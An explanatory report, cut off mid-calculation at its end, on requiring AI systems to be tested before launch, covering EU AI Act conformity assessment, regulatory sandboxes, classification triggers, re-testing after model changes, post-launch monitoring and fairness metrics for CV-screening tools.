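# Testing AI systems before launch: requirements, conformity assessment and regulatory sandboxes

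## What it means to require testing before launch

Some laws require an organisation to test an AI system, or to show that it meets set requirements, before anyone buys or uses it. For example, a company might want to sell several large employers a CV-screening tool that scores each application against the job advert and shows recruiters the highest scores first. A legislator who wants to protect applicants could require quite different things before the first sale: a signed statement from the company that the tool treats men and women alike, a certificate from an outside assessor, a licence from a public authority, a published report of test results, or a trial at two or three employers under a regulator's observation.

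### Providers, deployers and the moment of launch

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, dates from 2024, and legislators amended it in July 2026. The definitions in its *Article 3* are useful well beyond Europe. A provider, here the software company, is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer, here each employer, is an organisation that uses the system in its work.

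Placing an AI system on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of business, for distribution or use in the EU, whether or not anyone pays. An employer that builds a screening tool for its own recruiters never places it on the market, but it does put the tool into service, which triggers the same duties under the Act. The employer is then both provider and deployer. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) points out that calling a product a "beta" does not exempt a company, because the definitions cover free supply and a company's own use.

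Rules that apply before launch (lawyers call them *ex ante*) bar a company from selling a product until it has been tested. Rules that apply after launch (*ex post*) let the company sell first and address problems later, through lawsuits, fines or orders to withdraw the product. Federal discrimination statutes in the United States work the second way, since they do not require a vendor to pass a test before selling. In the best-known US hiring case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to handle job applications, in 2023. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley alleged discrimination for being Black, over 40 and disabled. Hale (2026), in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, reports that he also claimed the software shut him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered his applications.

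A law can set requirements for both before and after launch. The EU AI Act requires a conformity assessment before launch, which is a procedure that shows whether a system meets the legal requirements. It also requires providers to collect information about the system in use after launch so that they can correct faults.

### Five forms of the duty

Under self-declaration, the provider tests its own system, judges the results and signs a statement that the system meets the law. If the system fails, the provider must fix it before signing. An authority that later finds the statement false can order the system off the market. *Article 43* of the EU AI Act prescribes this form for European hiring tools, calling it "internal control" because no outside body is involved. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

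When an independent body does the assessment, it examines the provider's documents, tests the system where necessary, and grants or refuses a certificate. A provider without the certificate cannot lawfully sell the system, though it may correct the faults and apply again. The EU calls an organisation that a state has designated for this work a notified body, and the Act requires one for some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The assessor is usually a private firm under contract to the provider whose system it examines. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that scholars have criticised this arrangement.

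New medicines need premarket approval from a public authority. The company runs the trials and submits the data, and the authority decides whether the product may go on sale. If it refuses, the company can't sell the product until it returns with better evidence. The EU decided against this for AI. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, stresses that under the Act no public authority evaluates and authorises high-risk systems, which include CV filters and must meet set requirements before launch. Some people have advocated premarket approval for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. *Certified Safe* (2024) lists among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, who both spoke in favour of licensing before the US Senate.

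A published audit relies on public exposure. An outside auditor measures how the tool treats different groups and the results are published, but no official rules on whether they are good enough. A bad result can drive away customers or lead to a lawsuit, but the law itself penalizes only a missing audit. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, works this way. It puts the duty on the employer that uses a hiring tool, and Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the penalty as up to $1,500 per violation per day.

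In a supervised sandbox, a provider tests its system for a limited time under a plan agreed with a regulator. The regulator decides whether the trial may begin and can stop it if it goes badly. The provider then reworks the system while few people have been exposed to it. Sandboxes are often voluntary, and no provider in the EU has to enter one. Ahern adds that completing a sandbox creates no legal presumption that the system complies, so it must still go through the ordinary assessment.

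The five forms are easy to combine. A law might let most providers declare conformity themselves, require an outside assessment for the riskiest systems, and offer a sandbox for products that fit no existing test.

### Where the forms come from

Self-declaration and independent assessment came to AI from European product law, which covers goods such as toys and machinery. In May 1985 the Council (1985), where the governments of the member states meet, approved a "New Approach" to that law, partly to halt the "proliferation of excessively technical separate Directives for each product". From then on, legislation would state only the essential requirements, above all that a product must not endanger people when they use it as intended, and standards organisations would work out the technical detail. Following their standards was voluntary, but authorities had to accept that a product which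 followed them met the legal requirement, a rule known as the presumption of conformity. A manufacturer could use its own method instead, but then had to prove that the product was safe.

The manufacturer could offer as proof a third party's certificate or test results, or its own declaration. The resolution also generally barred member states from setting up their own controls before sale. Their inspectors were to spot-check goods already on the market and withdraw dangerous products regardless of their paperwork. The European tradition has therefore always combined a fairly light check before launch with policing afterwards, and the check's value depends on that policing.

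Software that ranks job applicants is hard to fit into this scheme. Ahern describes the AI Act as combining product-safety law with the protection of fundamental rights, but there is much more agreement on how to measure the strength of a ladder than on how to measure unfair treatment. In 1985, the Council wanted an independent body to attest that a product was safe where no standard existed. Under the AI Act, however, providers of hiring tools will declare conformity themselves whether or not there is a standard to follow. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's timeline.

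Regulatory sandboxes began in finance, with an idea taken from medicine. In March 2015 *FinTech Futures*, a report on new financial technology by Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, proposed that regulators borrow the clinical trial from the pharmaceutical industry. A firm would try its product on real customers after ethical approval, with an agreed protocol and a provisional licence, while the regulator watched closely. According to the government's case study *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), the finance minister took up the recommendation in that month's Budget and gave the job to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms.

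The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015) described a "safe space" where businesses could test products without immediately facing all the usual regulatory consequences. In its worked example, a firm would offer automated financial advice to a limited number of consumers, and human advisers would review each recommendation before any money moved. The firm would learn how people used the software and how the algorithm compared with a professional, without a bad recommendation doing any damage. The same precaution can be applied to the CV tool by having a recruiter read every application the software has marked down before the employer sends a rejection. The FCA took other features from clinical trials, including the option of testing only on customers who had given informed consent, and it planned to keep the right to close a trial. The sandbox opened for applications in June 2016, and the FCA's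 *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* records 146 applications and 50 supported firms in the first two rounds.

### The case for testing early

Harm from a hiring tool is hard to undo, because by the time anyone establishes that the software marked down older applicants, other people have the jobs. In the Workday suit, more than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination claim. The next hearing is on 9 March 2027, more than three years after Mobley filed, and will deal with whether those people and other applicants may sue as a group. The court will not yet have decided whether the software discriminated.

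The people affected often cannot see what happened to them. An applicant gets a rejection, or silence, and has nothing to compare it with. To belong to the group in the Workday case, a person must show that the company's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), drawing on the court filings, reports Workday's argument that there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. The company also says that the data the two sides exchanged contains no ages. The court has not ruled on these arguments, but if they are right, applicants would have great trouble proving this kind of harm even if it occurred.

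A tester can compare how a system treats otherwise identical candidates, which an applicant usually cannot do. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 language models 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, invited only one of the two candidates in 1,396 pairs. It chose the candidate with a distinctively White name in 953 of those pairs and the candidate with a distinctively Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total. No individual could detect a gap of that size from their own rejections, yet across one million applications from people with distinctively Black names it would mean about 21,000 fewer interviews. The researchers tested bare models with one fixed instruction, not a product on sale, so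 the result illustrates what a test can reveal but is little evidence of how any employer's software behaves.

*Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) credits the legal scholars Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski with the view that rules before launch let society shape a system while it is still being designed, whereas courts can mostly just award compensation for damage already done. Scherer observes that a finished AI system may be hard to control, but that this doesn't make its development harder to regulate. Ahern connects the EU AI Act with an older version of this concern, the Collingridge dilemma. If a society waits too long, a technology becomes too deeply embedded to change. But at the outset, when change is still easy, nobody knows enough about the technology's effects to say what should change, which supports the case against early rules.

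### The case against

Testing takes money and time, especially when the rules are unclear. The FCA cited evidence from other industries that regulatory uncertainty can lengthen the time to market by about a third and reduce a product's lifetime revenue by about 8%. The revenue figure comes from medical technology and reflects uncertainty about what the regulator wants, so it supports clearer tests at least as much as fewer tests. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, acknowledges that late standards and late preparations in the member states made compliance more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for hiring tools by sixteen months.

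Some critics would rather rely on liability than on testing before launch. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) notes that societies have restricted technologies in advance only in exceptional cases, such as nuclear power and human cloning, and that lawmakers long held digital companies liable only after a breach had occurred, partly to avoid obstructing new products. Liability is attractive because it adds no testing costs for the many products that never hurt anyone. But it depends on injured people noticing the injury and being able to trace it to a cause. A driver whose brakes fail can usually do both, while a rejected job applicant usually can't do either, so hiring software is a stronger candidate for early testing than many products that are physically more dangerous.

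A test before sale may miss how people really use the system, and this objection to advance testing is hard to answer. Workday says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, that two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A provider could test the default settings carefully and still learn little about the software's effects at an employer that has set it to reject everyone below a strict score.

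Results also go out of date. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, slightly favoured candidates with distinctively Black names, while its predecessor had leaned the other way. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. If a provider tested its tool in 2023 and later swapped in a newer model, the test results would no longer describe the product it sells.

New York's decision to hold employers responsible for the audit makes some sense, because they know which features they have switched on and what threshold they have set. But a provider can test a tool once for all its customers, while thousands of employers would each have to find an auditor, and many would have too few applicants to produce meaningful results.

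## Deciding which systems must be tested, and when to test again

Legislators who want AI systems tested before launch have to specify which systems the duty covers. The EU AI Act mainly applies it when a system's use appears on a list or when the system is part of a product that already needs a safety check. American state laws on frontier models use a different criterion, the amount of computing power used in training. Developers' own safety policies are based on what a finished model can do. The choice of criterion matters because each one misses systems that another would catch.

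### A list of uses

Annex III of the Act lists particular uses of AI in eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it includes the CV-screening tool. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A company can therefore work out whether a system is covered before building it.

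The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, rule out several ways of avoiding high-risk classification. Adding a human reviewer does not take a system off the high-risk list. A provider that splits its tool into modules, each harmless alone, must count them as one system if together they influence the decision. If sales material presents a general-purpose chatbot as suitable for every business task, its intended purpose includes hiring. Excluding hiring in the terms of service does not change this if the company's own examples show the chatbot ranking candidates.

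Annex III is a closed list, so it doesn't cover harmful uses that nobody thought to include. It covers the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance. It also leaves out software that rates a small shop's creditworthiness from business data alone, though the owner could lose their livelihood if refused a loan. Legislators know about such gaps, and the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI mention biased tools for assessing permit and licence applications as an example of harm from systems outside the high-risk class.

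The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block within three months. This is quicker than amending the Act, but it still depends on someone noticing the harm first.

### The exemption that providers grant themselves

Article 6(3) lets a provider conclude that its own system, though on the list, poses no significant risk. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which are easiest to see in a recruitment office:

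- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's written assessment.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human judgement.
- It prepares the ground for an assessment, for instance by translating applications.

A system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling means automatically evaluating someone from personal data, including predicting how well they will work, so a tool that scores applicants is profiling them. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* offers employers the rule of thumb that a system is probably high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career and probably not if it is purely logistical.

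A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before launch, register the system in an EU database and give the documentation to an authority on request. The 2026 amendments kept all three duties but shortened the registration form. The operative text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) deletes the short summary of the provider's grounds and the list of member states where the system is available. A rejected applicant can still look up which of the four conditions a provider relied on, but the database no longer gives the provider's reasons. The change saves the provider little work, because it must still write out its full reasoning.

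There is little evidence on how well companies make this judgement, partly because the classification rules do not apply yet. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, reviewed 106 business systems for *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It put 18% in the high-risk class and 42% outside it, and could not decide about the other 40%. It worked from drafts of the law, without any guidelines, so the share of unclear cases should be smaller now. However, its reviewers were specialists and were not classifying their own products.

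New York's experience hints at what happens when companies decide for themselves. Local Law 144 covers only tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's discretion, and each employer judges whether its own tool is covered. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded, rightly or wrongly, that it didn't apply to them. The European register at least shows which providers claim an exemption, so an authority can choose cases to check. If the authority disagrees with a provider, it can order the provider to make the system comply, and it can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties.

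### Being part of a regulated product

The Act's other route builds on the existing product laws listed in Annex I, which cover products such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is either one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product law requires an assessment by an outside body.

Legislators narrowed the definition of "safety component" in 2026 because they worried that the 2024 version covered more software than the risks justified. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software used solely for user assistance, efficiency, convenience or similar purposes does not qualify. In a lift, for example, the definition covers a camera system that stops the doors closing on a passenger, but not a program that decides which car answers a call.

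However, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts, whatever its purpose. An energy-saving lift controller, for example, would count if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. Providers therefore have to analyse how their software might fail as well as what they sell it for, and the change may be narrower than it looks.

Two other amendments narrow this route. Products that need an outside assessment only for reasons such as radio interference no longer make their AI high-risk. Legislators also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where the AI Act's requirements don't apply directly and must be imposed through the machinery rules instead.

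The product route works well for physical danger, because inspectors and test methods already exist. It does not protect job applicants, because no product-safety law covers CV-screening software.

### Computing power

General-purpose models have no single use, and most are not part of a regulated product. Some laws therefore classify them by the number of arithmetic operations used in training, which developers can estimate in advance. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

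Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements its law to affect AI governance worldwide, so other jurisdictions could copy a badly placed threshold.

In December 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published figures that cast doubt on the threshold, alongside an article by its chief science officer, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* notes that some of these models set new performance records. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that its count includes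 the reinforcement learning that follows initial training. California's count does too, so a difference in accounting doesn't explain the result. A commenter on the same post points out that "most" is consistent with Anthropic's largest models exceeding the threshold. The threshold has missed a good part of the frontier, though probably not all of it.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because models below it become more capable. Suppose better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After two years, a model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations could do what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ when the law passed. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold makes up for only about two years of progress.

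Anthropic has proposed such a cut. The Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026) quotes its co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June, and that the higher figure had already left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside the rules. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of the computation leading models use and could burden smaller developers. Adding a revenue test to the computing threshold would meet much of that objection, and California already reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

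The computing power used in training also does not indicate whether a model will discriminate. A small model that ranks CVs can treat women unfairly even if its training used millions of times less computing power than any of these thresholds.

### Measured capability

The alternative for general-purpose models is to test what they can do and set duties based on the results. Kaplan's figures support testing the finished model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic would test both a model's final capabilities and whether it can evade monitoring, and would also track how much of the work of developing new systems AI does.

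Some developers already use capability thresholds voluntarily. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how these developers specify worrying capabilities in advance and link test results to release decisions. In one kind of test, novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, to measure how much the model raises their success rate.

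If a law uses capability to decide which models must be tested, a developer has to test a model to learn whether the requirement applies. Capability measurements are also unreliable. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track for the role that policymakers expect them to play. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that models' ability to do AI research was improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A law that relied on capability alone would reward developers for weak tests, because models whose capabilities went undetected would escape the requirement.

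It seems better to screen models with a fairly low computing threshold, then use capability tests to decide which ones need a full assessment. A general index such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, could help with the screening, though a single score for overall ability cannot reveal a particular danger.

Four examples show how little the triggers overlap:

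| System | Listed use | Regulated product | Over 10²⁶ operations | Dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool built on a small model | Yes | No | No | No |
| Camera that controls lift doors | No | Yes | No | No |
| General model, 5 × 10²⁵ operations, able to help novices attack computer networks | Only if its provider presents it as suitable for one | No | No | Yes |
| Tool that scores applications for trading licences | No | No | No | No |

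The licensing tool escapes all four, and only a longer list of uses would reach it.

### When a change calls for a new test

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same deployer. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Correcting a spelling mistake on the recruiter's screen is not substantial, but adding software that analyses video interviews would be, unless the provider had planned for and assessed that use from the start.

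A provider can thus avoid repeat assessments by planning ahead. Under Article 43(4), when a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider fixed in advance and described in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews many medical devices before sale, has developed the same idea in more detail. Since December 2022, federal law has let manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with their application. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan describes the intended changes, sets a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software flags possible strokes on brain scans might expect to retrain it for new scanners. Its plan would name the type of scanner, the data for retraining and testing, the accuracy a new version must reach,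 and what the company will do if a version falls short. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can release versions that follow it without applying again.

The provider of a European hiring tool can write a similar plan, but no authority approves it before launch. The provider might use a vague entry such as "periodic model updates" to justify almost any change until an inspector objected. Legislators could prevent this by requiring a specific test and a numerical limit for every planned change.

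### When a supplier replaces the language model

Suppose the provider of the CV tool rents its language model from a larger AI company, which announces that it will retire the model in three months and offer a successor. The part of the tool that reads every application will then change, even though the provider has changed none of its own code. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap reversed direction between two generations of model, which is a good reason not to assume that the successor will behave like the current model.

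The provider remains responsible for the tool and needs the supplier's help. The amended Article 25 requires a written agreement between them covering information, technical access and other assistance. The duty extends to suppliers of open-source general-purpose models, and since the 2026 amendments a breach can lead to a fine. In a useful agreement, the supplier would promise to give advance notice of a model change, keep the old and new models available together for a period, and never swap in a new model under the same name without telling the provider.

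During that period the provider runs both models on the same 10,000 past applications, half from men and half from women. In this invented example, the old model shortlists 1,000 men and 950 women, or 20% and 19%. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.95. The new model shortlists 1,050 men and 800 women, or 21% and 16%, and the ratio drops to 0.76. The total shortlisted falls only from 1,950 to 1,850, so an employer who tracks only the length of its shortlists would miss the change in the ratio.

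If the original documentation planned for a replacement model and set a minimum ratio of 0.90, this version fails. The provider can adjust its instructions to the model and test again, or keep using the old model while it is still available. If a version passes this and the other planned tests, the provider can release it as a foreseen change, with updated documentation. If the provider didn't plan for a replacement, it has to decide whether the new model affects compliance, and a fall in the ratio from 0.95 to 0.76 makes it hard to argue that it doesn't. If compliance is affected, the provider needs a new conformity assessment before releasing the new version.

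Employers can also trigger the duty. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on the provider's obligations if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk use. A retailer that connects a general chatbot to its applicant files and has it rank candidates would become a provider. The chatbot's maker must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system.

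The rules for older products give providers a reason to keep outdated language models running. A hiring tool used in the private sector that is on the market before the duties start is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, and replacing its language model might count as such a change.

### Monitoring after launch

A provider that reruns the same test on the same applications will detect changes in its software, but it won't learn whether employers have altered their settings, different people are applying, or recruiters have stopped reading the applications that the tool ranks low. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect data after launch according to a plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

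An AI system can perform much worse in use than its developer reports. Epic, a supplier of medical records software, sold a model, widely used in American hospitals, that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. They measured the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, which would be 0.5 for guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap, but a hospital relying on Epic's figures could not have known the gap existed.

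Use can also change suddenly. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that daily sepsis alerts rose by 43% in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Sicker patients may have justified some of those alerts, so the increase doesn't prove that accuracy fell. Alert counts are still a warning sign that is easy to monitor, because a hospital can check them every day without waiting for diagnoses.

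For a hiring tool, the equivalent is a monthly count of how many applicants from each group reach the shortlist at each employer, along with how often recruiters overrule the ranking. Accuracy is much harder to monitor, since nobody learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job. Employers hold most of the monitoring data, so the provider has to secure access by contract. The 2026 amendments allow deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect bias, under tight safeguards, but do not oblige them to. The monitoring plan should also specify what result will lead to a new test, for example an impact ratio below 0.90 for two months running at any employer with enough applicants to make the figure meaningful.

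## Designing the fairness test

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias and correct it, but it contains no formula for bias and no score that a hiring tool must reach. The provider in the earlier example chose its own pass mark when it set a minimum impact ratio of 0.90 for its new language model. If legislators or standards bodies want two companies to run the same test, they have to decide which groups to compare, which outcome to count, how to measure the difference, where to set the threshold, how much data to require and what happens when a tool fails. They should decide this in advance, because a provider that picks its measure after seeing the results can often find one that its tool passes.

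### Groups and outcomes

The obvious groups to compare are the ones that discrimination law protects, but existing test rules cover them unevenly. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US agencies adopted in 1978, require employers to keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024). The guidelines do not apply to age or disability, so an employer could follow them fully and learn nothing about how its system treats older applicants, the group at issue in the Workday case. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of field experiments which found that employers discriminated against older and disabled applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

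Testing race and sex separately can hide a problem for people who belong to two groups. Suppose 500 white men, 500 white women, 500 Black men and 500 Black women apply, and a tool shortlists 150 white men, 150 white women, 150 Black men and 100 Black women. The selection rate is 25% for Black applicants and 30% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.83. Comparing women with men also gives 0.83. But the rate for Black women is 20%, compared with 30% for everyone else, a ratio of 0.67.

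Choosing which outcome to measure takes as much care as choosing the groups. The CV tool produces scores, an employer turns the scores into a shortlist, and recruiters decide whom to hire. Under the US guidelines, if the whole process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually leave its separate steps alone. That may be reasonable for judging an employer, but it is a poor rule for judging software, because interviewers might make up for the tool's bias at one company and not at another. A test of the tool should count who reaches the shortlist at several cut-offs, since each employer sets its own.

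Comparing selection rates can also make a disparity look smaller than comparing rejection rates does. If a tool shortlists most applicants, say 90% of group A and 75% of group B, the impact ratio is again 0.83. But the tool rejects 10% of group A and 25% of group B, so an applicant from group B is two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

### Three measures

The impact ratio compares how often the tool selects people from each group. If A is the group with the highest selection rate, then for any other group B:

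*impact ratio = selection rate of B ÷ selection rate of A*

A second measure looks only at qualified applicants, meaning those who would do the job well. The true positive rate is the share of them that the tool selects:

*true positive rate = qualified applicants selected ÷ all qualified applicants*

*gap = true positive rate of A − true positive rate of B*

If the gap is 0.15, qualified people in group B are 15 percentage points less likely to be selected than equally qualified people in group A.

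Calibration concerns the meaning of a score. If the tool gives a set of applicants a score of 0.9, about 90% of them should turn out to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. For every score *s*:

*share qualified among A's applicants with score s = share qualified among B's applicants with score s = s*

*On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration does not depend on any later decision. A provider can therefore check it without knowing where employers will set their cut-offs.

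### Why a law has to choose between them

All three measures describe something one would want from a fair tool, but problems arise when the base rate, the share of applicants who are qualified, differs between groups. In the invented example below, 500 of group A's 1,000 applicants are qualified, compared with 300 of group B's. The tool scores each applicant 0.9 or 0.1 and shortlists those with 0.9. One column shows group A's results, and the others show three possible results for group B.

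| | Group A | Group B, calibrated scores | Group B, equal error rates | Group B, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Shortlisted | 500 | 250 | 340 | 500 |
| Shortlisted and qualified | 450 | 225 | 270 | 300 at best |
| True positive rate | 90% | 75% | 90% | 100% at best |
| Share of shortlist that is qualified | 90% | 90% | 79% | 60% at best |
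| Impact ratio | – | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |

If scores are calibrated, a high score means the same thing in both groups, but the tool misses a quarter of group B's qualified applicants and only a tenth of group A's. If error rates are equal, the tool finds 90% of the qualified applicants in each group and wrongly shortlists 10% of the unqualified, but a high score is weaker evidence that an applicant is qualified if they are from group B. If selection rates are equal, the tool has to shortlist 500 people from group B, which has only 300 qualified applicants.

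Better software would shrink these conflicts without removing them, as a little algebra shows. Let *p* be a group's base rate and *v* the share of its shortlist that is qualified. Then:

*false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × true positive rate*

If *v* is the same in both groups and *p* is not, the groups cannot share both a true positive rate and a false positive rate unless the tool's shortlist contains no mistakes. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) reached this conclusion for tools that predict reoffending. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated, qualified people receive the same average score in each group, and so do unqualified people. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or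 the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those cases is nearly true. The result does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, shows what happens when nobody has chosen a definition of fairness. Critics found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool overestimated the risk posed by Black defendants more often than white defendants. Defenders answered that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Both findings could be true, and further analysis of the data could not settle which kind of fairness the courts should have required.

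A regulator's choice of fairness test depends heavily on what testers can observe. A hospital eventually finds out which patients had sepsis, so it can compare true positive rates and calibration between groups. An employer finds out how well people work only if it hires them, and past recruiters' ratings may contain the same bias the test is meant to detect. The impact ratio avoids this problem because it needs only counts of applicants and selections. However, a low ratio may reflect a real difference in qualifications, so the ratio makes sense as a first screen for hiring tools, followed by a closer look at any tool that fails.

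### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio comes from the 1978 guidelines. US agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is more.

The word "generally" allows for exceptions. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer has discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual set of applicants. Where the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period or at results from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A law that copied only the 0.8 figure would omit these qualifications.

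Because the threshold applies to the ratio of selection rates, a large gap in percentage points can pass while a small one fails. A tool that selects 60% of group A and 50% of group B passes, but one that selects 5% of A and 3.5% of B fails. The threshold also ignores the number of applicants. If 100,000 people from each group apply and the tool selects 30% of A and 25.5% of B, the ratio is 0.85 and the tool passes, even though group B gets 4,500 fewer places on shortlists and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

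### How much data the test needs

Suppose 1,000 people from group A apply and the tool selects 300, while 200 people from group B apply and it selects 50. The selection rates are 30% and 25%, so the impact ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes if the threshold is 0.8.

Another 1,200 applicants would have given a slightly different ratio, so the tester needs to know how far chance could have moved this one. The usual method works with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is:

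*√(1/300 − 1/1,000 + 1/50 − 1/200) ≈ 0.13*

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives a 95% interval from about 0.64 to 1.08. The data are compatible both with a tool that selects group B at less than two-thirds of group A's rate and with one that slightly favours group B.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Even with unlimited applicants from group A, the interval would still run from 0.66 to 1.06. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the number needed from each group, including when the groups are unequal. An audit that reports only its total number of applicants omits the most important figure, the size of the smaller group.

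The law also has to say who benefits from the doubt. If an authority must prove that the ratio is below 0.8, the tool in this example passes, as would almost any tool with few applicants from the affected group. If the provider must prove that the ratio is above 0.8, it needs a great deal of data. Assume that 0.83 is the true ratio, and that the provider wants an 80% chance of passing a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly:

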